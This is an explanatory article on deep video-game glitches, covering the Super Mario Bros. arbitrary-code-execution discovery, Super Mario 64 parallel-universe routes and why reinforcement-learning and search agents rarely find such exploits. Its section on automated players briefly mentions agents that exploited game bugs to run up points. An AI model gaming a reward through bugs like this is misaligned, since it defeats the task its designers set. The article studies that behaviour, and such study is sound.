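# Deep glitches that speedrunners find and automated agents miss

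## Glitches, speedruns and automated players

A glitch in a video game is behaviour that a player can trigger but the game's makers did not intend, such as a character sliding through a wall or a counter running past its maximum and ending the game. An exploit is a glitch or loophole that a player uses to gain score, time or progress. Some old games have long catalogues of glitches because people still compete at them and look for new ways to break them. In *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, Forward, Limmer and colleagues (2024) sorted 237 known glitches in four Super Mario games that Nintendo released between 1985 and 1996.

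A few of these exploits are very elaborate. The player SethBling finished Super Mario World (1990) in about 45 seconds without completing a single level. By jumping and throwing shells around the first level, SethBling moved several objects to exact pixel positions, which left a particular address in the console's memory. A second glitch then made the processor jump to that address, where the closing credits begin. Speedrunners still find new glitches in old games. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that a speedrunner discovered in the original Super Mario Bros. 40 years after its release.

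Automated players, programs that choose the inputs themselves, have found exploits too. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at the games company Electronic Arts trained programs that found six ways to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26 (*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*). Another agent, trained on the arcade game Q*bert, used a bug to run up points. But most of these tricks are short and lead almost directly to the reward. Automated players have rarely found anything as roundabout as the Super Mario World run.

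Automated agents may miss deep glitches because their search methods are too weak. Even if the methods are strong enough, the agents may see and control less of the game than a person with good tools does. Or perhaps hardly anyone has tried. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) describes speedrunning as "largely untouched by game AI research". Telling these explanations apart requires some understanding of what makes the glitches hard to find, which starts with how a game works.

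### A game as a machine of states

In every frame, a game computes its next state from its current state and an input. A frame is one step of the game's clock, usually a thirtieth or a sixtieth of a second. The state is everything in the game's memory at that moment, including what the screen does not show. Fujinuma and colleagues define a game similarly, with a fixed starting state, a finite set of inputs, and one frame of play for each input, so the list of inputs fully determines the run.

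Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, presents a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), the console for which Nintendo made Super Mario Bros., and describes the relevant hardware. The console has 2,048 bytes of general working memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the current world and a third the current level. The controller has eight buttons, which the game can read once per frame, about 60 times a second. An emulator, a program that imitates the console on a modern computer, produces exactly the same run every time it is given the same inputs from the same start. A whole run can therefore be stored as a list of numbers, with one byte per frame, or about 60 bytes for each second of play.

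Even a memory this small can hold about 10⁴⁹³² different patterns. The programmers had a tiny fraction of them in mind, and a glitch puts the game in a pattern outside that fraction, usually through rules that each look sensible. The wall jump in Super Mario Bros. is an example. On every frame, the game moves Mario according to his speed without first checking for walls, then pushes him back out if he has ended up inside one. When the player presses jump, the game checks whether there is a block under Mario's feet. When Mario runs into a wall, he is slightly inside it for one frame, and each brick in the wall counts as a separate surface. If his foot has caught a brick and the player presses jump on exactly that frame, the check succeeds and he jumps off the wall. Forward and colleagues put 45% of their 237 glitches in a class for faults like this, in which the game does things in an order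 that causes problems or fails to clear what earlier steps left behind.

What appears on screen can also be misleading. Players of Super Mario Bros. have long known a trick for reaching a level that the game displays as "World -1", although the game has no negative worlds. Murphy explains that the trick leaves the number 36 in the byte that holds the current world. The game has no symbol for a 36th digit, so it shows a blank where the world number should be. The cartridge has no data for world 36 either, so the game reads whatever is at that place in memory as if it described a level.

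### Who searches, and with what

An optimizer, in the broad sense, is any process, human or automated, that searches for behaviour with a higher score. Speedrunners are optimizers in this sense because they try to finish a game, or part of it, as fast as possible. They compete in categories with different rules. Some categories ban glitches, while "Any%" lets the runner reach the end by any means. Speedrun.com hosts more than 5.4 million runs, according to Cook and colleagues. A second group, the glitch hunters, looks for new tricks without necessarily performing them at speed.

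In a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), a person writes the run input by input in an emulator, using slow motion and save states, and then replays it, so human dexterity doesn't limit the run. A save state is a stored copy of the game state, which lets the person try the same jump a hundred times from the same instant and keep the best attempt. Cook and colleagues stress that people choose the inputs by hand, without AI search, and that working frame by frame lets them notice details that ordinary play would hide. Some tricks in Super Mario Bros. were at first performed only in TASes because they needed such exact timing, but human runners later learned to perform them.

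Reinforcement learning is the most common way to train an automated player. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) describe the basic form as trial and error, in which the program, or agent, takes random actions and training makes any that earn a reward more likely in future. An agent that never finds a reward by chance has nothing to learn from, so researchers have also built exploration agents, which they train or program to reach new states as well as higher rewards.

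Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions and replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. Part of Murphy's program works this way, though he does not use the term. It keeps 40 candidate futures, each a series of inputs 50 to 800 frames long. In every round it drops the five with the lowest scores and replaces seven more with mutants of the best one. To make a mutant, it cuts off the second half of the series, builds a new ending from random pieces, and occasionally swaps left with right and A with B throughout.

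A fuzzer is a tool from software testing and security work that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and keeps those that produce something new, such as a crash or a stretch of code that no earlier input had reached. Fuzzers seem suited to finding glitches, but Forward and colleagues report that glitch hunters do not typically use them. Glitch hunters take the game apart to see how it works, try to recreate odd events that other players have reported, or repeat an action in case something goes wrong. The last method can be slow. Players of The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker long suspected that they could get past a certain barrier, but it took years before somebody did it by accident, and more years before anyone could do it again.

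### Four properties of a deep glitch

Four properties explain much of why some glitches turn up in an afternoon of careless play while others stay hidden for decades: how long the input sequence is, how precise each input must be, how much the glitch depends on values not shown on screen, and how long it takes to produce any benefit. A glitch is deep if it is extreme in at least one of these, even if it is shallow in the others.

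A glitch that takes a long time to reach does not necessarily require precise timing. In Super Mario Bros., a player who has collected 128 lives and then loses one gets a "game over", because the number no longer fits the way the game counts. Collecting 128 lives takes a lot of play, but no button press has to fall on an exact frame. The wall jump takes only one button press, but it has to land within a sixtieth of a second. Timing this strict can rule out a glitch for an automated player before the search begins. Cook and colleagues point out that agents in the Mario AI competition made decisions 25 times a second, while the original game runs at about 60 frames a second. At that rate, even a very capable agent could not perform a trick that depends on one exact frame.

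The invisible vine is an example of a glitch that depends on a hidden value. If a hammer kills Mario while he is climbing a vine in level 5-2, he restarts the level still climbing, although there is no vine, because the game does not clear that value. The glitch is quick and needs no unusual timing, but to understand it, a player has to work out that the game has kept the old value.

Delay is the gap between the first necessary step and the first sign that it was worth taking. In Super Mario 64, Mario triggers a race against a turtle, Koopa the Quick, by coming near him. If Mario is in the air at that moment, the clock doesn't start until he lands. Forward and colleagues describe how players use this to finish in zero seconds, by flying from cannon to cannon across the level without touching the ground and landing at the finishing flag. They gain nothing until they land. The Super Mario World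 credits run is deep in all four respects, since it takes a series of jumps and throws to exact positions, these build an address in memory, and the reward comes all at once.

A program that judges game states by their screen images misses glitches that depend on a hidden value, and one that keeps only what has already raised the score misses glitches that pay off after a long delay. Length and precision make a glitch harder to find by multiplying the number of input sequences a program might have to try.

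### The arithmetic of blind search

Each of the eight buttons on an NES controller is either up or down, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs per frame. Suppose a glitch needs one particular input on each of ten frames in a row, and a program tries random ten-frame sequences from the right starting state. Each try has a 1 in 256¹⁰ chance of success, so the program needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ tries on average. Murphy found that his emulator took roughly half a millisecond to compute a frame, so a ten-frame try takes about five milliseconds.

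| Ten exact frames, if the search has | Average number of tries | Time at half a millisecond per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 256 inputs per frame and nothing saved | 256¹⁰, about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 190 trillion years |
| 4 inputs per frame and nothing saved | 4¹⁰, about 1 million | about an hour and a half |
| 256 inputs per frame and every correct frame saved | 10 × 256 = 2,560 | just over a second |

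Faster computers do not rescue the first row. A machine a million times as fast would still need 190 million years.

The second row covers the case in which only two buttons matter, either because the game ignores the other six or because the searcher knows enough to leave them alone. There are then four possibilities per frame, and the search can be finished in an evening. Real searches rely heavily on restricting input in this way. Murphy cut a recording of his own play into ten-frame pieces and let the program combine only those, because players hold a button for many frames at a time and almost never press left and right together. But a search that can produce only normal-looking input will miss any glitch that needs abnormal input. Cook and colleagues make the same complaint about the simplified sets of moves that researchers give their agents.

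The estimate of a million tries holds only if the searcher already starts at the right frame. If the ten inputs could begin anywhere in a five-minute run, there are 18,000 possible starting frames, and the search takes about three years instead of an hour and a half.

Blind search works when the series of inputs is short and the search starts in the right place. Cook and colleagues tested it on the spike jump, a basic trick in the platform game Celeste Classic. Spikes kill only a player who moves towards them, so a character can rise through them from below, touch the floor, recover the ability to dash in mid-air and jump away. The program entered random inputs on every fifth frame, began each attempt at the test spot and scored the result. It rediscovered the trick after a short series of runs. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but the result is modest because runners already knew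 the trick and the researchers had placed the program right in front of it.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) contains a well-known earlier version of the example in the table's third row. It describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can work on one dial at a time and needs only about 500. The number of possible combinations is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the clicks. Simon's burglar never repeats a try, which halves both averages compared with the random searches in the table, which can repeat.

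Salimans and Chen showed a similar collapse in reinforcement learning with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the first reward is a key on the far side of a room. To get it, an agent has to go down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder, and the chances of managing each step at random multiply together. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded one successful playthrough and started the agent just in front of the key, where a single jump was enough. Once it had learned that jump, they gradually moved the starting point back until the agent was playing from the beginning. In a toy version with N correct moves in a row and two choices each time, ordinary learning takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps and their method on the order of N². The N² arises because the agent has N moves to learn, and learning each one means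 playing on to the reward, up to N steps away.

The finished agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording. It also used a key that reappears after a while, which neither researcher had known about. An agent that practises along a known route can evidently find things outside it. But somebody had to find the route first, and no such recording exists for an undiscovered glitch.

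### Signals of partial progress

Without a recording, the search needs another way to measure progress. Murphy's first program followed the third row of the table almost literally. On each frame it restored a save state, tried all 256 inputs and kept the best. It judged them by places in memory whose values had tended to rise while a human was playing, such as the score or Mario's position in the level. The program failed even though it could read every byte of working memory. At best, Murphy writes, Mario "twitches in place". One input rarely changes anything important by the next frame. To clear a tall pipe, the player has to hold the jump button for 40 or 50 frames, and there is no sign of progress after the first.

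Later versions of Murphy's program looked hundreds of frames ahead and got through the first level without trouble, but they got stuck at a ledge with four coins in World 1-2. Coins raise the score, so Mario jumped up to the ledge, reached a dead end and bumped against the wall until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends on that part of the level. A reward that leads an agent away from its goal can be worse than no reward, and reinforcement learning researchers call such rewards deceptive.

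*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) used novelty instead of the score to measure progress. Its agent keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it without random moves, and then explores from there, because an agent that adds random moves while retracing a long, exact path will usually stray from it. Any new situation goes into the archive, whether or not the agent has scored. On Montezuma's Revenge, this gave an average of more than 43,000 points without a recorded demonstration or special knowledge of the game, almost four times the previous best.

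Deciding which states count as new is difficult. There are far too many distinct states to store, so in its basic form the agent shrinks each picture to a grey image 11 pixels wide and 8 high and treats states with the same image as one. This works well for rooms and ladders, but the agent can't distinguish two states that differ only in a value off the screen. It would probably treat Mario with a forgotten vine in memory the same as Mario without one.

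An automated player may get no sign of progress while it is setting up a deep glitch. Halfway through the Super Mario World credits run, the shells lie in slightly odd places and memory holds part of an address, but the score hasn't risen and the player is no closer to finishing the level. Someone who already knew which bytes had to change could program the search to save its place whenever one of them became correct. Without that knowledge, the search can't distinguish useful changes from the rest, because memory changes on every frame for reasons unrelated to progress. Murphy's program had this problem too. Some of the values it had learned to increase were connected with frame counters and the position in the background music, which advance on their own. At times during development, every candidate future it considered consisted of pressing no buttons.

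## Arbitrary code execution in Super Mario Bros., found after 40 years

Arbitrary code execution (ACE) means making a running game execute instructions that the player has placed in its memory. Early in 2026, a group of speedrunners achieved it in the original Super Mario Bros., which Nintendo released in 1985, using only the controllers and the reset button. One of them, 100th_Coin, had already run code in the game by preparing it in Super Mario Bros. 3 and then swapping in the older game mid-run, according to TASVideos, a site that judges tool-assisted speedruns. The 2026 method needs no second game. The search for it took about a year and began because a related Mario game crashed on someone who wasn't looking for glitches.

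### A crash in The Lost Levels

The Japanese Super Mario Bros. 2 (1986), which Western players know as The Lost Levels, uses the same engine as the original. On 13 March 2025 LuigiSidekick, who had no connection with speedrunning, was playing it on a Nintendo Switch and posted clips on Twitter. In one, Mario falls into lava beside a castle wall in 8-4, the last level. The game stops, and the Switch shows an error and returns to its menu.

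Fifteen days passed before speedrunners noticed the clip, not several weeks as GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip* says. On 28 March Simplistic6502 saw it, reproduced the crash in an emulator and worked out the cause. *Mario's Next ACE*, in the speedrunning newsletter The Gold Split, calls it a miracle that anyone noticed, since games crash for all sorts of reasons. Another player, threecreepio, then found a way to use the crash to trigger the closing credits. web2000 built this into a full tool-assisted speedrun and submitted it on 1 April under the account name alexyweb.

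### How the Lost Levels exploit works

*Submission #9613* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025), the notes to that run, traces the crash to how the game tracks enemies. The game has six slots for enemies and similar objects, and a zero marks a slot as empty. Most enemies need one slot, but Bowser and the long firebar, a rotating chain of flames, need two. When one of these appears, a routine looks for an empty slot for the object's second half, but it doesn't stop at the end of the list. If the first half has taken the last free slot, the routine continues into the memory after the list and writes to the first zero byte it finds.

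The first time this happens, the game doesn't use the zero byte, so play continues normally. The second time, that byte is no longer zero, and the routine continues into the next list, which records what kind of enemy is in each slot. A green Koopa Troopa, a walking turtle, is enemy number 0. If one is present, the routine treats its 0 as an empty slot and overwrites it with 132, an enemy number that doesn't exist in the game. The value is 128 plus the number of the slot that holds the first half of the firebar, which is 4 in this case.

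The player therefore has to meet a long firebar twice with the slots full. Level 8-4 is a maze that sends players back if they take a wrong route. In *Submission #10076*, 8BitPlumber, KingKappa and colleagues (2025) used the same exploit in All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros., a 1986 promotional version with an almost identical last level. They took the wrong route on purpose so that the same firebar would load again. A lost player would also pass it twice, which may be how LuigiSidekick ran into the crash.

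On every frame, the game looks up the address of the program code for each enemy in a table. For enemy 132 it looks far past the end of the table, finds unrelated bytes and jumps to the address that they happen to form. That address is in working memory. The processor has no way to distinguish data from instructions, so it executes whatever numbers it finds there. The six bytes that matter are these:

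| Byte | What the game keeps there | Value in the exploit | Effect as an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Timer that starts when Mario takes damage | 254 | Three-byte instruction that takes the processor past the next two bytes |
| 1864 | Coins collected in the level | 0 | Part of the same instruction |
| 1865 | Always zero | 0 | Part of the same instruction |
| 1866 | Buttons held on controller 1 | 108 (B, Select, Up, Down) | Jump to the address stored in the place named by the next two bytes |
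| 1867 | Buttons held on controller 2 | 141 (A, Up, Down, Right) | Byte 141 |
| 1868 | Always zero | 0 | Completes the number 141 |

Bytes 141 and 142 hold the horizontal positions of Mario's two fireballs. In web2000's run, the fireballs leave the numbers 129 and 170 there, which together form the address 170 × 256 + 129 = 43,649. This address is in the routine that starts the ending, which normally runs when Mario touches the axe at the end of the game.

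The remaining problem is that the damage timer stays at zero until something hits Mario, and the processor treats zero as an instruction to interrupt the program. On the disk system for which Nintendo made the game, the processor resumes two bytes later. It goes from byte 1863 to 1865, reads another zero there, and reaches 1867, which holds the second controller's input. Holding B and Select on that controller sets the byte to 96, the instruction to return to where the program came from. The game runs normally as long as the player holds both buttons. Once Mario takes damage, the timer jumps to 254 and the player can switch to the inputs in the table.

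Very little of this is visible on the screen. After the first overflow, the game looks normal. After the second, it crashes unless the player is holding the right buttons on a controller that a one-player game doesn't need, in which case it still looks normal. The other visible steps look like poor play, with Mario going the wrong way in a maze, shooting fireballs at a wall and getting hurt. The score rises only by the usual points for enemies and items. An agent with only one controller could not perform this version.

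The exploit saves about 20 seconds. web2000's run took 7:44.82, compared with 8:04.83 for the ordinary TAS on TASVideos at the time. *Submission #10211* (HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues, 2026) later took off another nine frames. threecreepio, LeKukie and Niftski worked out a set-up that a person can perform, and within about a month of the discovery Niftski had used it in a complete run to beat his own record by more than 12 seconds. In the site's discussion, web2000 pointed out that 95% of the route was the same as before, and TASVideos decided to list the run in a separate category.

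### The search in the original game

alexyweb and colleagues already knew that the original Super Mario Bros. contained the same faulty routine. They wrote that none of its levels arranged the enemies in a way that would produce an invalid one, and that the cartridge version would probably crash in any case. The Gold Split also thought it unlikely that the exploit would spread to other Mario games, though its writer hesitated to make a definite judgement.

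threecreepio looked anyway, expecting to confirm that it was impossible. The notes to the eventual run, by threecreepio and the other finders, describe the search in detail, including the many ideas that failed. threecreepio chose the version for the Famicom Disk System, a disk drive that Nintendo sold in Japan for the Famicom, the Japanese NES. On this version the interrupting instruction doesn't crash the game. It also has a different "World -1", which players call the Minus World.

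Players reach the Minus World by getting Mario through a brick wall in level 1-2. On the cartridge, it is a single underwater level that repeats until the player turns the game off (Axios, *The Super Mario "glitch" that started it all*, 2025). On the disk, it has three levels and an ending, and Phil (2006) got through them in a tool-assisted speedrun of 2:58.20 (*Submission #1329*). The disk version also reads part of its own program code as the enemy list for the first of these levels, so the level contains a great many enemies, including several Bowsers, which can trigger the overflow.

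From April to October 2025, threecreepio tried every combination of these enemies that the game would produce, repeatedly giving up and coming back. Underwater, Mario can't stomp on enemies, and they don't turn around when they collide, which left few ways to arrange them. The Koopas never appeared when threecreepio needed them. On Christmas Day 2025, threecreepio set up a group chat with Kosmic, Lain and Simplistic6502, and they went over the obstacles.

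During one of these conversations, threecreepio and Kosmic noted that the glitch would work if the level's only Goomba, a mushroom-shaped enemy, could walk to the right. threecreepio then realised there was a roundabout way to do this. Completing the game once unlocks a harder second round in which Buzzy Beetles replace the Goombas. A Buzzy Beetle turns to face the player when it lands, and the one in this level falls from high up. If the player stands on the right side of the screen, the beetle walks right until it is close to Bowser and fills the slot that had stayed empty.

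There was still no green Koopa, so the list of enemy kinds had no zero for the routine to overwrite. The first Bowser fills the unused bytes on either side of that list. When the second one appears, the routine runs past the list and reaches the byte that records what the player's character is doing, such as jumping or climbing. That byte is zero while the character is on the ground. If Bowser is in the last of the five ordinary slots, the routine writes 132 to that byte, and the game again reads past the end of a table and jumps to a meaningless address.

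This time the address belonged to the Picture Processing Unit, the chip that draws the image, rather than to memory. When the processor reads from that address, it gets whatever data the chip is handling at that moment. *Super Mario Bros. 1 ACE FAQ*, which -7 wrote before the discovery, describes an earlier route to the same address, through a Bowser in a glitched world. -7 called this the best lead known at the time, but warned that reads from the chip can vary between consoles and that nobody had got useful code to run. threecreepio also doubted that it could be useful.

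100th_Coin knew more about reads from this part of the chip because he had just written an emulator test that covered them, and had found that popular emulators made small mistakes there. He worked out that at the moment of the jump, the chip would return the vertical position of the last object on its drawing list. In this level, that object was a Blooper, a squid whose vertical position the player can influence. The processor would read the same number three times in a row and execute it as an instruction.

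The group now only had to choose the value of one byte. 100th_Coin had his emulator try all 256 values, and about 20 of them changed memory in places that looked useful. threecreepio checked each change against a disassembly, a listing of the game's program as readable instructions, to see what it would do. Most did nothing helpful. One broke the routine that scrolls the screen and sent the processor through working memory to within 20 bytes of where the game stores controller inputs, but the group found no way to get it the rest of the way.

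Simplistic6502 then suggested playing as Luigi, the second player's character. The game stores a 0 for Mario and a 1 for Luigi, and the processor happens to have that number loaded when it reaches the graphics chip, so playing as Luigi moves some of the changes one byte further along. threecreepio went through the new possibilities and found that if the Blooper's height is 156, the processor writes 8 into the routine that moves power-ups. This could not happen on a cartridge, where the program is in read-only memory, but the disk system copies the game from the disk into memory that a program can overwrite.

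When a routine ends, the processor takes its return address from the stack, a pile of stored values. The altered instruction leaves one extra byte on the stack, so the next time a power-up finishes rising out of its block, the processor puts together the wrong address and continues in working memory, 22 bytes before the stored controller inputs. Fifteen minutes after trying this change, threecreepio could run any code.

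### The finished run

The finished run uses these pieces in a different order from the one in which the group discovered them:

| What the player does | What changes in memory | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| Gets Mario into the Minus World and completes it | The game unlocks the harder second round | A famous old glitch, then an ending |
| Starts again and lets Mario die, so that Luigi has a turn | One byte changes from 0 to 1 | A lost life |
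| Takes Luigi back to the Minus World, past the flagpole, and draws the Buzzy Beetle to the right | The last spare enemy slot fills up | A beetle following Luigi |
| Lets the first Bowser appear | Two unused bytes fill up | Another enemy |
| Lets the second Bowser appear, with Luigi on the ground and the Blooper at the right height | One byte of the game's program changes | A crash |
| Presses reset and starts in level 3-1 | The changed byte stays as it is | A new game |
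| Hits a block and waits for the power-up to rise | The processor starts to execute controller inputs | The ending |

The screen doesn't show a player how close the next step is. The score is even less useful because it is lost when the reset ends the game. The changed byte survives the reset but has no effect until a power-up appears. If the Blooper is at another height, the results can be more striking. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* shows a title screen in the wrong shades and describes a continuous rain of coins. From such effects, a player can tell that something in the program has changed, but not whether it can lead to ACE. HotHardware also describes a first crash and reset before the decisive one, whereas the finders' notes describe only the reset after the program has changed.

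Level 3-1 is the starting point because the processor executes the 22 bytes between the entry point and the controller inputs, and each has to be harmless as an instruction. One of these bytes stores the scenery behind the level. In 1-1 its value is 2, for mountains, which freezes the processor, but in 3-1 it is 3, which does no damage. Another byte depends on which enemies are present, so the player has to stomp on one flying Koopa and kick its shell into another. The player also has to stop at an exact position so that the processor can return safely to the game afterwards.

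Simplistic6502 then wrote the payload, the instructions that the player enters with the controllers. The final version has twelve instructions, entered one per frame, which takes a fifth of a second. It builds the addresses it needs partly from the horizontal positions of Mario, the power-up and the kicked shell. Then it changes the world number to 8 and marks the last castle as finished.

On a real console the run doesn't always work. The main processor and the graphics chip keep time separately, and their clocks line up in one of four ways, more or less at random, each time the console is switched on. In at least one of the four, the processor reads the wrong number from the chip. Other differences between consoles lower the odds of success further. Kosmic got the run to work on original hardware at least three times. An automated search on an emulator could find the step where the processor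 reads from the chip only if the emulator imitated the chip correctly at that exact moment.

The exploit doesn't save time. HotHardware gives its fastest route as 5:15, "about 30 seconds" behind the world record, but the gap is closer to 21 seconds. LeKukie holds the record with 4:54.365, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Super Mario Bros. (Any%)*, and the previous record was only three frames slower. The gap is also about 21 seconds against the best tool-assisted time for the ordinary route, which is 4:54.26 according to GamesRadar's *it took 490 days but the super mario bros speedrun world record*.

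Even the figure of 21 seconds depends on all these times being measured by the same rules, and HotHardware doesn't say whether they were. The rules can make a large difference. 8BitPlumber and colleagues give their run as 5:10.855 by TASVideos' rules and 4:49.856 by the rules for human speedruns. The finders agree, however, that their run is slower than the ordinary tool-assisted one. The game has to be completed once before the real set-up can begin, and completing it took Phil almost three minutes.

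### Accident, reading and transfer

LuigiSidekick caused the crash by accident, filling the enemy slots in the right way without knowing that they existed. The crash was dramatic enough to be worth posting, but the clip showed only that something was wrong in 8-4, not what it was or how to use it. Simplistic6502 and threecreepio worked that out in a few days by studying the program.

The discovery in the original game also came mostly from reading, together with knowledge of the hardware that few people have. Trial and error had mixed results. threecreepio spent months trying combinations of enemies without success. 100th_Coin's test of 256 values produced a usable list, but by then the group knew exactly which byte mattered and when. A program trying random inputs from the start of the game would have had to complete the Minus World, switch to Luigi, return, and line up the beetle, both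 Bowsers and the Blooper before any of those 256 values made a difference.

How much of the method carried over varied between games. In All Night Nippon, 8BitPlumber and colleagues could reuse nearly all of it, with a different slot for the firebar and a new target address. The original game had the same faulty routine, and the goal was still to get the processor to the controller inputs, but every step in between was new. The final method corrupts the player's own state and never creates an invalid enemy, so alexyweb and colleagues may have been right that no level can produce one. Still, threecreepio began to look only after the success in The Lost Levels, so without the crash this search might not have happened, at least not then.

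The group also kept going though they had no prospect of a faster time. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* quotes Kosmic as saying the point was "the achievement of making it possible and solving it". An optimizer that kept only faster runs would have discarded the glitch even if it had found it.

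## Super Mario 64 without the jump button

In the A Button Challenge, some players of Super Mario 64 (1996) try to collect a single star or finish the whole game while pressing A, the jump button, as few times as possible. The game has 120 stars, and the normal route to the last level requires 70. A route that saves one press can take a day longer. Speedrunners would reject it, but in this challenge it counts as progress, so players have developed exploits that need extremely long preparation.

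The article *A Button Challenge* on Ukikipedia, a wiki about the game's inner workings, traces early versions of the challenge to 2001. Thiago Trujillo later counted about 263 presses, in a list that left out a few stars. The count was about 212 in August 2013, when a player called pannenkoek2012 posted his first video on the challenge, and it fell to 118 within four months. By December 2025 it was down to 13 on the first Japanese version of the game and 15 or 16 on the others. The 13 presses come from ten obstacles, some of which a full run has to pass more than once.

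Players also count half presses. According to Kotaku Australia, a full press means pushing the button down, holding it and releasing it. If a trick needs only the hold or the release, the player can enter the level with the button already down, which counts as half a press for a single star. In a full run, the trick can add nothing to the count, because the player can keep holding the button after an earlier press that the run needs anyway.

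### Twelve hours of preparation

In January 2016 pannenkoek2012 published a route for Watch for Rolling Rocks, a star in the level Hazy Maze Cave, that needed only half a press of the jump button. The route took 14.8 hours. The tool-assisted run of 2012, which used the button freely, had collected the same star in about 14 seconds.

Without jumping, Mario has trouble gaining enough height. GamesRadar+'s *After 7 years, the most infamous meme in the history of Mario* describes a route in which the player manoeuvres a scuttlebug, a spider-like enemy, into position. Mario then spends about 12 hours building up speed. He uses it to move through a series of "parallel universes", invisible copies of the level, and returns at the right place to bounce off the scuttlebug and reach the star.

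Players who are allowed to use the A button can gain speed much faster. According to the notes for a 2026 tool-assisted run that collects all 120 stars, a long jump multiplies Mario's speed by 1.5. The game caps the result at 48 units per frame when he moves forwards but not when he moves backwards, so repeated backward long jumps increase his speed exponentially. Starting from 48 units per frame, he would need only 22 of them to reach a parallel universe if he lost no speed in the air.

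A long jump needs the A button, so pannenkoek2012 instead used hyperspeed walking, in which Mario gains speed on certain underwater slopes. Because the gain per frame is tiny, this takes twelve hours, or about 1.3 million frames. Mario seems to be stuck in one place the whole time.

### Invisible copies of the level

The copies exist because the game uses two kinds of number for Mario's position. According to Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe*, it stores the position in floating-point numbers, which can be extremely large. When it looks for a floor below Mario or a ceiling above him, it first cuts each number down to a 16-bit integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A number outside that range wraps around, like an odometer that has passed its last digit. These are some examples along one horizontal direction:

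| Mario's true position | Position in the floor check | What the game finds there |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | The ordinary floor |
| 40,000 | 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536 | Nothing, because this is outside the level |
| 66,536 | 66,536 − 65,536 = 1,000 | The same floor as in the first row |
| 263,144 | 263,144 − 4 × 65,536 = 1,000 | The same floor again |

This creates a grid of copies of the level, 65,536 units apart. The copies have floors Mario can stand on but no walls, enemies or stars, because the game uses his true position when it checks for walls and objects. He has to return to the real level to collect anything. The pannenkoek2012 Wikia suggests that the programmers never expected Mario to get this far. No level is large enough, and normal limits on his speed keep him well short of the first copy.

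To get there, he has to cross a lot of empty space. The game divides each frame's movement into four quarter steps and cancels the rest of the movement if there is no floor at the end of one. It doesn't check the space in between, so Mario can cross the gap if every quarter step takes him from one copy to another. On level ground this requires a speed of 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 units per frame, or a multiple of it. That is more than 5,000 times the top speed of a forward long jump.

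The speed has to be very close to this value. If it is 1% too high, Mario lands about 655 units off after the first quarter step and about 2,621 units off after the fourth, which may put him past the edge of the floor. If the first quarter step succeeds and a later one fails, he stays in the last copy he reached. On the original console, a cancelled quarter step on the ground can crash the game.

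The console can crash before Mario is fast enough to reach a copy. To work out how far to tilt his body as he walks, the game multiplies his speed by 16,384 and converts the result to a 32-bit integer. At a speed of 131,072, half of what he needs to reach a copy, the result is 2³¹. This is one more than the largest number that fits, and the overflow can cause the crash.

Slopes complicate the calculation because Mario covers less horizontal distance on them at the same speed. The game builds its floors from triangles, and each triangle has its own "syncing speeds", at which his quarter steps line up with the copies. Kotaku Australia quotes pannenkoek2012's account of one frame in a later version of the route. Mario takes the first quarter step from one triangle and moves one copy across, then takes the other three from a second triangle and moves six copies across. The same speed had to work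 for both triangles, and pannenkoek2012 found "much to my surprise" that it did. If it hadn't, Mario would have stopped after one quarter step and the game would have crashed.

Ukikipedia compares planning such a route to moving in five dimensions, with three numbers for Mario's place within the level and two for the copy he is in. Very little of this appears on screen. Most versions of the game crash if the camera enters a copy, so the player leaves the camera in the real level. A program that compared screen images would detect almost no change during the 12 hours of preparation. Tracking Mario's speed instead would show steady progress, but nothing in that measurement would mark 262,144 as special.

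### Shorter routes, and an 86-hour run

In 2017 pannenkoek2012 cut the route for Watch for Rolling Rocks to 5.4 hours. Another player, Iwer Sonsch, had worked out how to use a steeper underwater slope, where Mario gains speed faster, and pannenkoek2012 recalculated the route from there. In October 2023 he published a route without parallel universes. Players had found a glitch that moves an elevator outside the level, and Mario can ride it to gain the height he needs. This route takes six minutes and no presses, but the count for a full run stayed the same because the half press had not added to it.

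Elevator Tour in the Volcano, a star in Lethal Lava Land, became easier even more abruptly. In the old method, the player pushed a bully, an enemy that shoves Mario around, to a position outside the level. Mario then ran into it for around 20 hours, until it was fast enough to knock him across a few hundred parallel universes. GamesRadar+'s *The most infamous challenge in Mario speedrunning has a new strat* puts the whole process at about 26 hours. In 2024 supermarble94 showed how to reach the star in 59 seconds. The player gets the bully stuck in a certain wall and bounces Mario off it into a pole. Lava waterfalls then bounce him to the star.

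The 59-second route is about 1,600 times as fast, and expert players missed it while using the 26-hour one. The first route found therefore gives only an upper limit on how much preparation a goal requires. A glitch can look very deep because nobody has found the shallow way to do the same thing.

Players have found some long waits harder to avoid. In May 2024 the player Marbler became the first person to finish the game without pressing A. According to Automaton's *Super Mario 64 was just beaten without pressing the A button*, he started on 18 May, collected 70 stars and finished after 86 hours, 48 minutes and 30 seconds. He played the version Nintendo sold for the Wii, a later console, because even the best players still need one press on the original.

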